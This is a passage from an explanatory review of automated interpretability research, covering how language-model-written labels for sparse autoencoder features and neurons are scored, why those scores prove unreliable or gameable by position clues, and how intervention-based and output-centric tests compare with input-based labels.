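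The comparison with deletion also depends on calibration. The researchers had only 10,000 predictions per feature to estimate the rescaling from. When they matched the predictions to the true activations on the test prompts themselves, the rebuilt model did better than deletion. They expect that 100,000 predictions per feature would have had a similar effect, but 10,000 prompts already required 327 million predictions. The claim that labels are no better than nothing is therefore shaky, though it is much safer to say that they fall far short of rebuilding the layer.

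No direct replication seems to have appeared, but later work is relevant to several of the objections. *FADE* reports that explainers write better labels when they are stronger or see more examples. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model and its variants explain that model's features better than other models do. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer on feedback from the features' activations. In one case, texts written from a feature's existing label, "third-person singular verbs", failed to activate it. The trained explainer identified the trigger as the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts written from that description activated the feature more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia.

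The repair test by Tigges and colleagues is the most encouraging later result. But it covers only the strength of high activations, so it doesn't show whether a reader can pick out a few active units among thousands of inactive ones.

Labels are slightly worse for the features that contribute most to an SAE's total activation, where errors matter most, and a stronger model may not close the gap. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave a judge model a feature's label and three passages on which the feature had low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank them. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge succeeded 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of features by contribution, and 64.1% for the rest. On six of the SAEs, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, both wrote and judged the labels, and the gap persisted in all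 six.

### Too short, or in the wrong words?

A label can lose information because it is too short, in which case a longer text in the same language would restore what is missing. It can also lose information because the language has no words that match the unit, and then even a long text would not restore it.

Zhang and Wang tested explanation length directly on 2,240 features from 28 SAEs. When they asked for 15, 30 or 60 words, ranking accuracy rose just slightly, from 57.3% to 58.9% to 60.2%. But the average explanation grew only from 23 words to 35, so the experiment is weak evidence of how accurate a full-page explanation could be.

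Shorter labels can also be as accurate as longer ones. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced English sentences with a small formal language. It has symbols for an exact string, all forms of a word, and a category such as colours, which can be combined or restricted to a context. One English label began "The presence of the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference", while the formal version just specifies the string "54". The formal descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the better of two standard English methods, and were about as accurate, so much of a typical English label is evidently padding. The formal language still uses English words to specify its categories, so it removes ambiguity without adding any concepts.

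In the "Hates" example, the first explainer failed to find the correct description, which is short and uses ordinary words, so the example fits neither kind of loss. An evaluator has to rule out this sort of error before attributing an inaccurate description to the limits of language.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that the vocabulary is part of the problem. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a machine's concept will seldom match the nearest human word. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a unit that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The familiar word encourages researchers to assume that the unit's concept is the human one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would instead call the concept "sentiment"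 with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

Other machine concepts may have no close human equivalent. The paper's example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and may have rested on a pattern that people had never named. People can sometimes learn such concepts. In a study of the chess program AlphaZero, researchers extracted new concepts and taught them to four top grandmasters.

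Instead of coining a new word, people can combine existing words into a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but they think the description would often be too cumbersome to use. For example, people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". If a description can always replace the missing word, much of the argument about vocabulary becomes one about brevity, because a long enough label need not lose anything.

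Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by adding new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They froze the model and trained only each new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word at the input. The training examples paired requests for "a [new word] answer" with answers of the desired kind, such as short or flattering ones. They then asked Gemma twelve questions about what the word meant, had a stronger model condense the replies into a paragraph, and put that paragraph into the prompt instead of the word. They scored the word and the paragraph by how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers each one closed.

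| Desired answers | New word | Paragraph | Best existing one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the paragraph did nearly as well as the new word, while single existing words did badly, as one would expect if brevity were the main problem. The exception was the word for frequent use of "like", where the paragraph scored low. English can express that concept well, so the low score reflects a poor description.

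The experiment cannot settle the question for concepts that have no English name, because the researchers specified all seven of its concepts in English. They came closer to such a concept with a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the request used the new word, and 28% when it contained five examples instead. The researchers did not compare the new word with a written description, which they would have to do to test the argument.

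Outside researchers got less favourable results. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two new words on Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap, about as much as a plain English instruction (94.8%). For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% against the new word's 69.2%. When a prompt contained both new words, the score for suitability to children fell to 23.4%. Being able to combine new words is supposed to be one of their main advantages, and the Gemma experiments had found that combinations worked quite well.

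These words all steer a model's answers, but none of them names a unit inside the network, so we don't yet know whether new words would make better labels for units. A person also can't read an embedding, and would have to learn the new word from examples or from a description in existing words.

When prompted for synonyms of a new word that meant "single-sentence", Gemma produced "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. If explainers use existing words in this way, a label could be nearly sufficient for another language model but mislead human readers.

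### Short descriptions of monkey neurons

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), which seems at first to contradict the Pythia result, described neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain. V1 handles simple features such as edges, and V4 responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture. The study used "digital twins", networks trained to predict the recorded responses of individual neurons, and included only the 438 V1 and 205 V4 neurons that the twins predicted well.

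For each neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and took the 15 with the highest predicted responses. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had written detailed captions of the photographs, condensed the 15 captions into a short description, for example of a glossy, eye-like shape. It then used the description to write 15 new prompts for an image generator. The researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled the resulting images, and recorded the twin's highest response.

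For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best image produced a stronger response than 95% of the photographs did, and for 84.4% it produced a stronger response than 99% of them. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked about as well in V4. Of the 166 neurons suited to this test, 97.6% had an image that lowered the response below the 5th percentile.

The same study found that the text loses information. The researchers measured how similar each pair of V4 neurons was, first using neural activity and then using the neurons' preferred images or text describing those images. The similarities based on activity had a correlation of 0.52 with those based on the images, but only 0.36 with those based on the captions or on the short descriptions. The correlation rose to 0.43 when the researchers used images generated from the descriptions, so part of the apparent loss may come from how they represented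 text as numbers.

Both results can be true because the monkey test is much less demanding. A description only has to lead to one image that strongly activates the neuron, without predicting the response to an ordinary photograph. It could still pass if it mentioned only one of three unrelated things the neuron responded to. In the Pythia experiment, the simulator had to give a value for every feature on every token it was tested on, and each false alarm counted against it.

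Choosing the best image also makes the test easier. If each generated image had an independent one-in-five chance of passing, the best of 15 would pass for about 96% of neurons (1 − 0.8¹⁵). The study's baseline, in which 8.8% of V4 neurons passed the 95th percentile with random photographs, probably understates the role of luck. One photograph in twenty passes that threshold by definition, so the best of 15 random ones should pass for about 54% of neurons, even without rotation. At the 99th percentile, the best of 15 should pass for only 14%, far below the 84.4% achieved with the descriptions, so the descriptions do carry information about what the neurons, or at least their twins, respond to. The researchers have not yet shown the images to monkeys, and they warn that the twins, the captioner and the image generator all learned from similar photographs.

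The search over rotations matters most in V1, where neurons often respond to an edge at an exact angle. V1 descriptions did as well as V4 ones at finding activating images, but the search supplied the angle, just as quantile normalization supplied the numbers missing from Pythia's labels. Descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons reached the 5th percentile for only 56.6% of them. Lad and colleagues can't tell whether English is too coarse for such features or current models describe and draw them badly. Neuroscientists already have a better notation for V1 neurons, the Gabor function, a formula that gives the angle and spacing of the stripes a neuron responds to as numbers.

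## Whether the scores given to labels measure the labels

Most claims about the quality of labels rest on a score that a language model helped compute. The score is supposed to depend on the label, but it also depends on which examples the evaluator picked, how the evaluator laid them out, which model did the scoring, and whether the unit has a describable pattern. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to separate these influences.

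### Four scores

The simulation score, the oldest of the four, is the correlation between the activations *s* that the scorer predicts from the label and the true activations *a*, over all tokens of all excerpts together:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) ÷ √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²)

where *ā* and *s̄* are averages. Suppose a unit is active only on "Tuesday", its label is "days of the week", and the text is "see you Tuesday or maybe Friday". The true activation is 8 on "Tuesday" and 0 elsewhere, while the scorer predicts 10 on both days. The correlation is 0.63. It would be the same if the scorer had predicted 5 on both days, because correlation ignores scale. A label can therefore have a high simulation score even if the predicted activations are all far too large, as they were in the Pythia experiment before rescaling.

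Simulation takes a lot of computation because it requires a prediction for every token. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that take less, detection and fuzzing, which require only a yes or no for each passage. In detection, the scorer judges whether the unit is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the label. The marks show where the unit is active, or, if it is inactive throughout the passage, the evaluator has to choose some tokens to mark.

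A common way to grade the answers is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages that get a "yes" + share of non-activating passages that get a "no")

With 20 activating passages and 5 others, a scorer that gives 18 correct yeses and 3 correct noes has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.75. A scorer that always answers "yes" would be right on 80% of the passages but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, no better than guessing. Some researchers instead report the AUC, which is the probability that a random activating passage gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one. When the only ratings are yes and no, and a tie counts as half, the two measures are equal.

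Purity, which comes from *FADE*, measures how consistently the texts that activate the unit most strongly express the concept in the label. The scorer rates ordinary texts 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the concept, and the evaluator drops the 1s and ranks the rest by the unit's activation. For each text that expresses the concept, the evaluator finds the share of texts at or above its rank that express it. Purity is the average of these shares. If the first and third of four ranked texts express the concept, purity is (1 + ⅔) ÷ 2, or 0.83. Low purity means that unrelated texts also activate the unit strongly, so purity is closer to what Huang and colleagues call recall than to what they call precision.

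### Scoring well without the label

These tests measure a label only if nothing else reveals which passages activate the unit. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for other clues in 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each activating passage is a 17-token window cut around the feature's strongest activation, and in 91.3% of these windows the peak is on the central ninth token. The marks in these windows therefore almost always include the centre token, while those in non-activating windows almost never do.

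Answering "yes" whenever the centre token was marked, without looking at the label or the text, would give a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had the labels. Counting marks works nearly as well as checking the centre token (0.969), because the non-activating windows have 3.6 marks on average and the activating ones have 1.9.

The figure of 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the program that placed them, but had to guess which version had been used. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks in non-activating windows. If those positions were random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not significantly more than half. The counting rule doesn't use those positions, so the finding that one can score well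 without the label doesn't depend on the guess.

The language models that did the scoring seldom followed the centre mark when it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen found 16 such passages for each of three scorers. Eleven were activating passages with no mark in the centre, and the scorers still answered "yes" to 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were non-activating passages with a marked centre, and every scorer answered "no" to all five. Sixteen passages are too few to rule out a small influence, however. It is unclear whether the scorers used the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where counting marks also worked well (a rank correlation of about 0.3), but those features may simply be easier.

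Other tools contain similar clues. In EleutherAI's current scoring program, every non-activating passage has a mark at the same fixed position, and answering "yes" only when that position is unmarked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. OpenAI's 2023 data lists each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. Predicting constant activity in those five and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations from the labels. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the excerpts, so it couldn't have exploited it, but the comparison shows that a simulation score can come largely from distinguishing strong excerpts from random ones, without predicting which tokens activate the neuron.

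To remove the position clue, Chen tested 49 of the features on 64-token windows cut from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random position. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options instead of generating text. Its simulation score was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. This is good evidence that the labels contain information about the features and that the scorers use it. Most of Jev's score (0.285 of the 0.331) came from picking out the right tokens within a window.

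The same labels had scored 0.478 with Jev on Neuronpedia's windows, so the level of a score means little unless one knows how the evaluator built the test. The two sets also differ in window length and mix of examples, so the clue may not account for the whole drop. Chen recommends publishing each score alongside the best score a rule can get on the same passages without the label. For fuzzing, the evaluator can also remove the clue by drawing the marks in non-activating passages from the same distribution as those in activating ones. Any rule that uses only the marks then has an expected balanced accuracy of exactly ½. Chen proved this but did not build such a test.

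### The same label with different scores

Even without such clues, a score is of little use if repeating the test gives a different result. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored SAE features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied one part of the procedure at a time, using five random draws of examples, four corpora, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each label. They used Gemini Flash for all the scoring.

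They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes from one repetition to the next. A reliability of 1 means each feature gets the same score in every repetition. At 0, a feature's score in one repetition does not help predict its score in another, and small negative estimates mean much the same. The table gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

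| Score | New draw of examples | New corpus | New explainer | Paraphrased label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01 / −0.08 | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.48 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label hardly changes its score, except in fuzzing, but drawing new examples from the same corpus can change it a great deal. One Pythia feature got nearly the same label from all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Low reliability across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently on computer code than on Wikipedia.

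The researchers also checked whether the ten best features in one draw were among the ten best in another. With about 240 features, two random sets of ten would share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, the overlap between draws was 0.8 times the chance level on Pythia and 1.0 times on Apertus, so using this score to pick the ten "most interpretable" features for closer study would be no better than picking at random. For detection and purity, the overlap was at most about twice chance. Fuzzing had the highest overlap, at 6.2 and 4.5 times chance, or only two or three shared features out of ten. When only the wording of the labels changed, nine of Pythia's ten best features by detection score stayed the same.

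Researchers often use such scores to argue that one SAE design is better than another. van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs and estimated how much of the variance, excluding variance between features, came from the design and how much from each of the four other choices. Draws accounted for about half the variance in simulation scores and more than 60% in purity. The corpus accounted for 60% in detection on Pythia and 46% on Apertus. The SAE design accounted for 15% in detection on Apertus and 3% or less in every other case. Some percentages differ between the paper's main text and its appendix table (for draws in simulation on Pythia, the text gives 59% and the table 50%), but the design's share is small in both. A difference between two papers' scores could therefore easily come from the choice of corpus or examples.

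There are reasons to think scores can be more stable than this. Each feature had at most ten activating and ten non-activating passages, and the simulation prompt in the appendix specifies one number per text, not one per token. Chen's natural windows supplied about 640 tokens per feature, and the feature rankings from two halves of that data agreed closely enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.89 with another ranking. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing, so they could hardly have distinguished good features from bad ones. On the Neuronpedia runs, they averaged 0.838.

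Average simulation scores also varied widely between draws, from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia, and the five draws ranked in the same order on Apertus. Luck in sampling examples should mostly cancel out over more than 150 features, so something else probably differed between the draws. A shift that affects all features equally lowers the reliability figure without changing their order. But it can't explain why the top ten features changed, so the warning about picking individual features still applies.

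### Good scores for random networks

Another check is to run the whole procedure on a model that has learned nothing, where it should fail. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose parameters they had set at random. In many settings, across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising, the labels for these SAEs' features scored about as well as those for trained models.

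A good score on a random network shows that the label predicts when the unit is active. Labels can do this because a random network still tends to turn the same word into similar vectors. An SAE can find a feature that is active on "pizza", and the label "the word 'pizza'" will be true and its score justified, even though the network can't have learned the feature. A high average score therefore can't show that an SAE has found something a trained model learned to compute. This doesn't mean that the labels are false, or that the features found in trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing against a random network and measuring how abstract the features are, since a feature for a single word is much less surprising in a random network than one for sarcasm.

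Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when and how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder holds the features' directions. In their most successful control, the directions started out random and could move only slightly during training. GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for 200 features, then judged which of 100 passages activated each one. Its average accuracy was 0.88 for the restricted SAE and 0.90 for a normal one.

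This control is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with some quite different direction that training favours. In the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. The encoder was also free to learn, and the score depends only on when a feature is active. When the researchers froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Label scores therefore do seem to fall when the activation patterns are largely random, but they can't be used to validate the directions, since restricting those lowered the score by only 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how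 researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

Evaluating a label requires a record of which inputs contain the concept. Researchers can also test a score by introducing errors into this record while leaving the network unchanged. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 19 existing evaluation methods into a common mathematical framework and proposed two such tests. The Missing Labels Test removes the concept from some inputs in the record, and the Extra Labels Test adds it to inputs where it doesn't belong. A sound score should drop in both cases, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that many common scores do not change even after massive changes to the record.

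The methods that fail include testing a label only on inputs that strongly activate the unit, mixing top examples with random ones, and relying on AUC alone. Testing only on strongly activating inputs fails because a label that covers all text is never wrong on them. AUC fails because most units are rarely active, which also caused the many false alarms in the Pythia experiment. If a unit is active on one token in 1,000 and its label fits that token and nine others of the 1,000, the label is ten times too broad, but its AUC and balanced accuracy are still above 0.99.

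### A bad label or an incoherent unit

A low score can mean that the explainer missed the pattern in the text a unit responds to, or that the unit responds to unrelated text and there was no pattern to find. A better explainer can help only in the first case.

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the interpretability of features without using labels. In their intruder detection task, a judge sees four passages that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, and has to pick the intruder. Guessing is right 20% of the time. The intruder has about as many marked tokens as the other passages, chosen at random, so that the marks don't give it away. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test can also cover weak activations.

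Human judges spotted the intruder 65% of the time on 56 features from a small language model, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. If a label scores badly, the label is probably wrong when judges can spot the intruder, but the problem is more likely the feature itself when they can't.

Passing the test doesn't show that a unit matters to the model. Random directions might well pass too, since people saw patterns in the top examples for such directions in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The test also treats a unit as the same thing at every level of activation. In one variant, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different level from the rest. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time. This suggests that at least some features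 look different when they are weakly active, and a single short label would be unlikely to convey that difference.

*FADE* keeps the label but uses four scores, including purity, to separate features that don't match their description from features that are themselves defective. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) returned to human judgment in *DECODE*. Their system shows an expert a feature's activating examples, along with labels from three explainers and three scores for each label. The expert then assigns the feature to one of five categories: the labels explain it well, they miss a pattern in spelling, they miss a pattern in context, the feature is active on examples with nothing in common ("noisy activation"), or it splits a concept with another feature at an arbitrary boundary. For instance, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta" except "state", which had its own feature.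 Each feature's label looked accurate until an expert compared the two.

Three experts each spent about two hours on the 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each assigned between 7,123 and 7,613 features to the category "noisy activation" and only about 800 to 1,430 to "missed patterns". If these figures are right, most of the failures come from the features themselves, and better explainers would fix few of them.

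The figures are rough, however. The experts personally assigned only 16, 20 and 25 features to noisy activation, and classifiers trained on their decisions assigned the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that one of them had categorised with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' own decisions matched this reference fairly well, with F1 scores from 0.60 to 0.65 averaged over the five categories. The classifiers' decisions scored only 0.23 to 0.29, although the 233 features were harder than average for a classifier. All three experts still agreed that noisy activation was the main failure.

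On the same reference set, a rule that used only automatic measurements, without anyone looking at the examples, classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained and just 10% as noisy. But the rule was lenient, since it counted a feature as well explained if its average score was above 0.35, although guessing gives 0.5 on each of the three scores. A stricter threshold would presumably have classed fewer noisy features as well explained.

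### What the scores are good for

Agreement with people is some evidence for automated scoring. In intruder detection, the accuracies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the human judges had a rank correlation of 0.85 across the 56 features, and the people mostly found features somewhat easier to interpret than the model did. This suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see. However, the human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves. The result also supports only the use of language models to judge units, and doesn't extend to scores for labels. For those scores, Paulo and Belrose note that earlier comparisons with people had found lower agreement, though some of the shortfall may come from giving people and models slightly different tasks.

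The other defence of scoring is that it is practical at scale. Nobody can read a million labels, and tests that intervene on each unit are too slow to replace scoring for that many. The scores needn't be right about every label at that scale, as long as they put the labels in roughly the right order. The evidence that they do is mixed. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's windows and on natural text ranked the 49 features similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, although the scores themselves were at very different levels. Choosing among several labels for the same feature was harder. When Chen split one set of windows in half, the best-scoring label differed between the halves for 25% to 31% of features, so ten windows per feature were too few to identify the best label.

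Whether the order is useful also depends on what it is used for. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and compared their average label scores with how well their features could steer a model's output. The SAE with the higher label score was better at steering in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. When Wang and colleagues used only the features with the strongest effects on the output, the relationship disappeared.

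An average score over many features is fairly good evidence that a set of labels contains real information, provided the scores come from a single procedure and are compared with scores for shuffled labels. A score for one label is much weaker evidence. An auditor who finds a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" with a detection score of 0.9 still has to read its examples, including weak ones and near misses, before relying on the label.

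## Describing when a unit is active versus what it does

A label can predict when a unit is active and still be a poor guide to changing the model. Suppose an engineer wants a model to stop writing about a topic and switches off a unit labeled with that topic. This works only if the model uses the unit to write about the topic. Huang and colleagues distinguish between information that a unit encodes and information that the model uses. A unit encodes information if an observer could work it out from the unit's activation. The model uses that information if changing the activation changes the output accordingly. Later layers may ignore the unit or get the same information from other units.

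Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that is strongly active on the word "primary", so the label "the word 'primary'" is true. They then steered the model by amplifying this feature while the model continued the words "She saw a". Weak amplification had no effect, and medium amplification produced a sentence about a teacher, which they also counted as no effect. Strong amplification made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Someone who had only the label would have expected the model to write "primary" instead. By contrast, amplifying a feature in layer 22 makes the model write fluently about hair, but none of the tokens that activate the feature most are among the hair-related tokens it promotes.

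Arad and colleagues gave 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most when projected directly onto the model's output vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how likely the best-placed token on the list becomes when the feature is amplified. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, but a feature that matters only through later computation would also score low, so low scores don't show that a feature is useless.

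### Swapping a neuron's value between two prompts

To test whether a model uses what a neuron encodes, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which give the neuron the value it has on a different input. Their example is a neuron with the label "years", in a model that can complete "The year after Y is":

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
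2. Run the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Read the next token. If it is "2001", the neuron carries the year. If it is still "2024", the model must be getting the year from somewhere else.

In symbols, the label passes if, for every base prompt *b* and source prompt *s*,

output(*b*, with the neuron set to *a*(*s*)) = output(*s*)

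where *a*(*s*) is the neuron's activation on *s*. The model has to solve the task perfectly beforehand, because otherwise a wrong answer could be its own mistake. Unlike strong steering, the swap uses only values that the neuron really takes on some input.

Huang and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL, whose precision and recall they had already found to be low. They chose six concepts (numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals), which cover about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the labels. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. Since a concept may be spread over many neurons, they ranked the neurons by the score of the label that tied each one to the concept, then swapped groups ranging from the top 1% to all of them. For comparison, they also swapped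 random neurons, and neurons whose activation best tracked the concept's words in the test prompts.

On most tasks, neurons picked by their labels changed the answer about as often as neurons picked at random. Picking neurons by labels about numbers worked better than chance, but still far worse than picking them by how well they tracked the words. Huang and colleagues conclude that the labels have little or no causal efficacy, and that anyone using them to decide which weights to edit might as well choose neurons at random.

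One objection is that single neurons are the wrong unit. The researchers never found a task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer in the expected way, so no label for a single neuron could have passed, however well GPT-4 had written it. They accept this point, but the results for groups of neurons still count against the labels. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that best tracked the words (1,280 of 6,400) produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So the model does use particular groups of neurons, and the labels did not identify them. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the labels, because the tracking method used the test prompts, while GPT-4 had written its labels from general text.

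### Labels drawn from what a unit promotes

If labels written from inputs miss a unit's effect, an explainer can look at outputs instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second, TokenChange, amplifies the feature on 32 random snippets of text and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. Unlike TokenChange, which intervenes on the running model, VocabProj skips all the layers between the feature and the output. For the "primary" feature, VocabProj would suggest "primary", because the top tokens in its direction are forms of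 that word, while steering produces "school". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj works worse in early layers.

The researchers tested every label in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model containing the feature wrote 12 short texts while the researchers amplified that feature, and 12 more for each of two random features. A judge model was given the label and all three sets and had to pick the set that matched the label, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

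For SAE features from Gemma 2's residual stream (the running state that each layer adds to), labels written from activating examples passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 54.9% for TokenChange labels and 56.5% for VocabProj labels. Activating examples generally worked better on the input test. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence improved results on both tests, and for Gemma 2 the combined labels beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on each. One exception was a set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for which another group had written several labels per neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. Those labels passed the input test 89.8% of the time, more often than any combination did.

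These gains still leave many labels failing the output test. The input test is lenient, because a label can pass on a small difference in average activation. Output-based labels also depend on whether the feature's effect can be expressed in tokens, so they would be a poor fit for a feature that tracks position in a text.

Combining the input and output descriptions can also reveal a meaning that neither has alone. One feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For the other 59, the second label added information: 23 had labels that described complementary aspects, 23 had an output label that was a more general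 version of the input label, and 13 had labels with no clear relation.

Evidence about a feature's outputs can also help find inputs that activate it. About 1,850 of the features in the study were "dead": no text in the usual dataset activated them. Prompts built from VocabProj and TokenChange activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in feed-forward layers. Most of the successes came from very short prompts containing one of the promoted tokens. Only 12% of the features activated this way responded to a sentence written from the label, so the tokens were evidently more useful than the English descriptions of them.

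### Scoring a label by intervention

Intervention scoring grades an explanation by the effect of changing the unit. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) samples 40 prompts for each feature, 10 for writing the explanation and 30 for scoring it. The procedure cuts each prompt off at the first token that activates the feature, then amplifies the feature from that token onward while the model continues the text. A variant sets the feature to zero instead.

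A strong push changes the text more than a weak one, so features must be compared on a common scale. The paper uses KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from their usual values. For each feature, it searches for the push strength that produces a chosen divergence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adopted this method for their output test, and *SAEExplainer* now reports both an input score and an output score of the same kind.

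The 2024 paper found a negative correlation between intervention scores and scores based on inputs, which Arad and colleagues describe as weak. A high detection score is therefore no reason to expect a label to describe the feature's effect. The practical value of checking outputs is clearest in steering. On features from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546, on a scale from 0 to 2, by dropping features with low output scores. In layer 31 the score rose only from 0.387 to 0.470. (Their headline figure of a two- to threefold improvement compares these results with lower scores that other researchers had published for unfiltered features.)

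### Training a model to predict an intervention

Intervening on every unit takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a model could predict what an intervention would do. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests this with simple facts. The researchers run Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", but replace the activation at one token, across a quarter of the layers, with one from "Rome is the capital of". The answer may stay "France" or change, for example to "Italy". A fine-tuned copy of Qwen receives the prompt, the location of the change and the replacement vector, and must predict whether the answer changes and what it becomes.

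| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Whole prediction correct | Content of the answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 71.0% |
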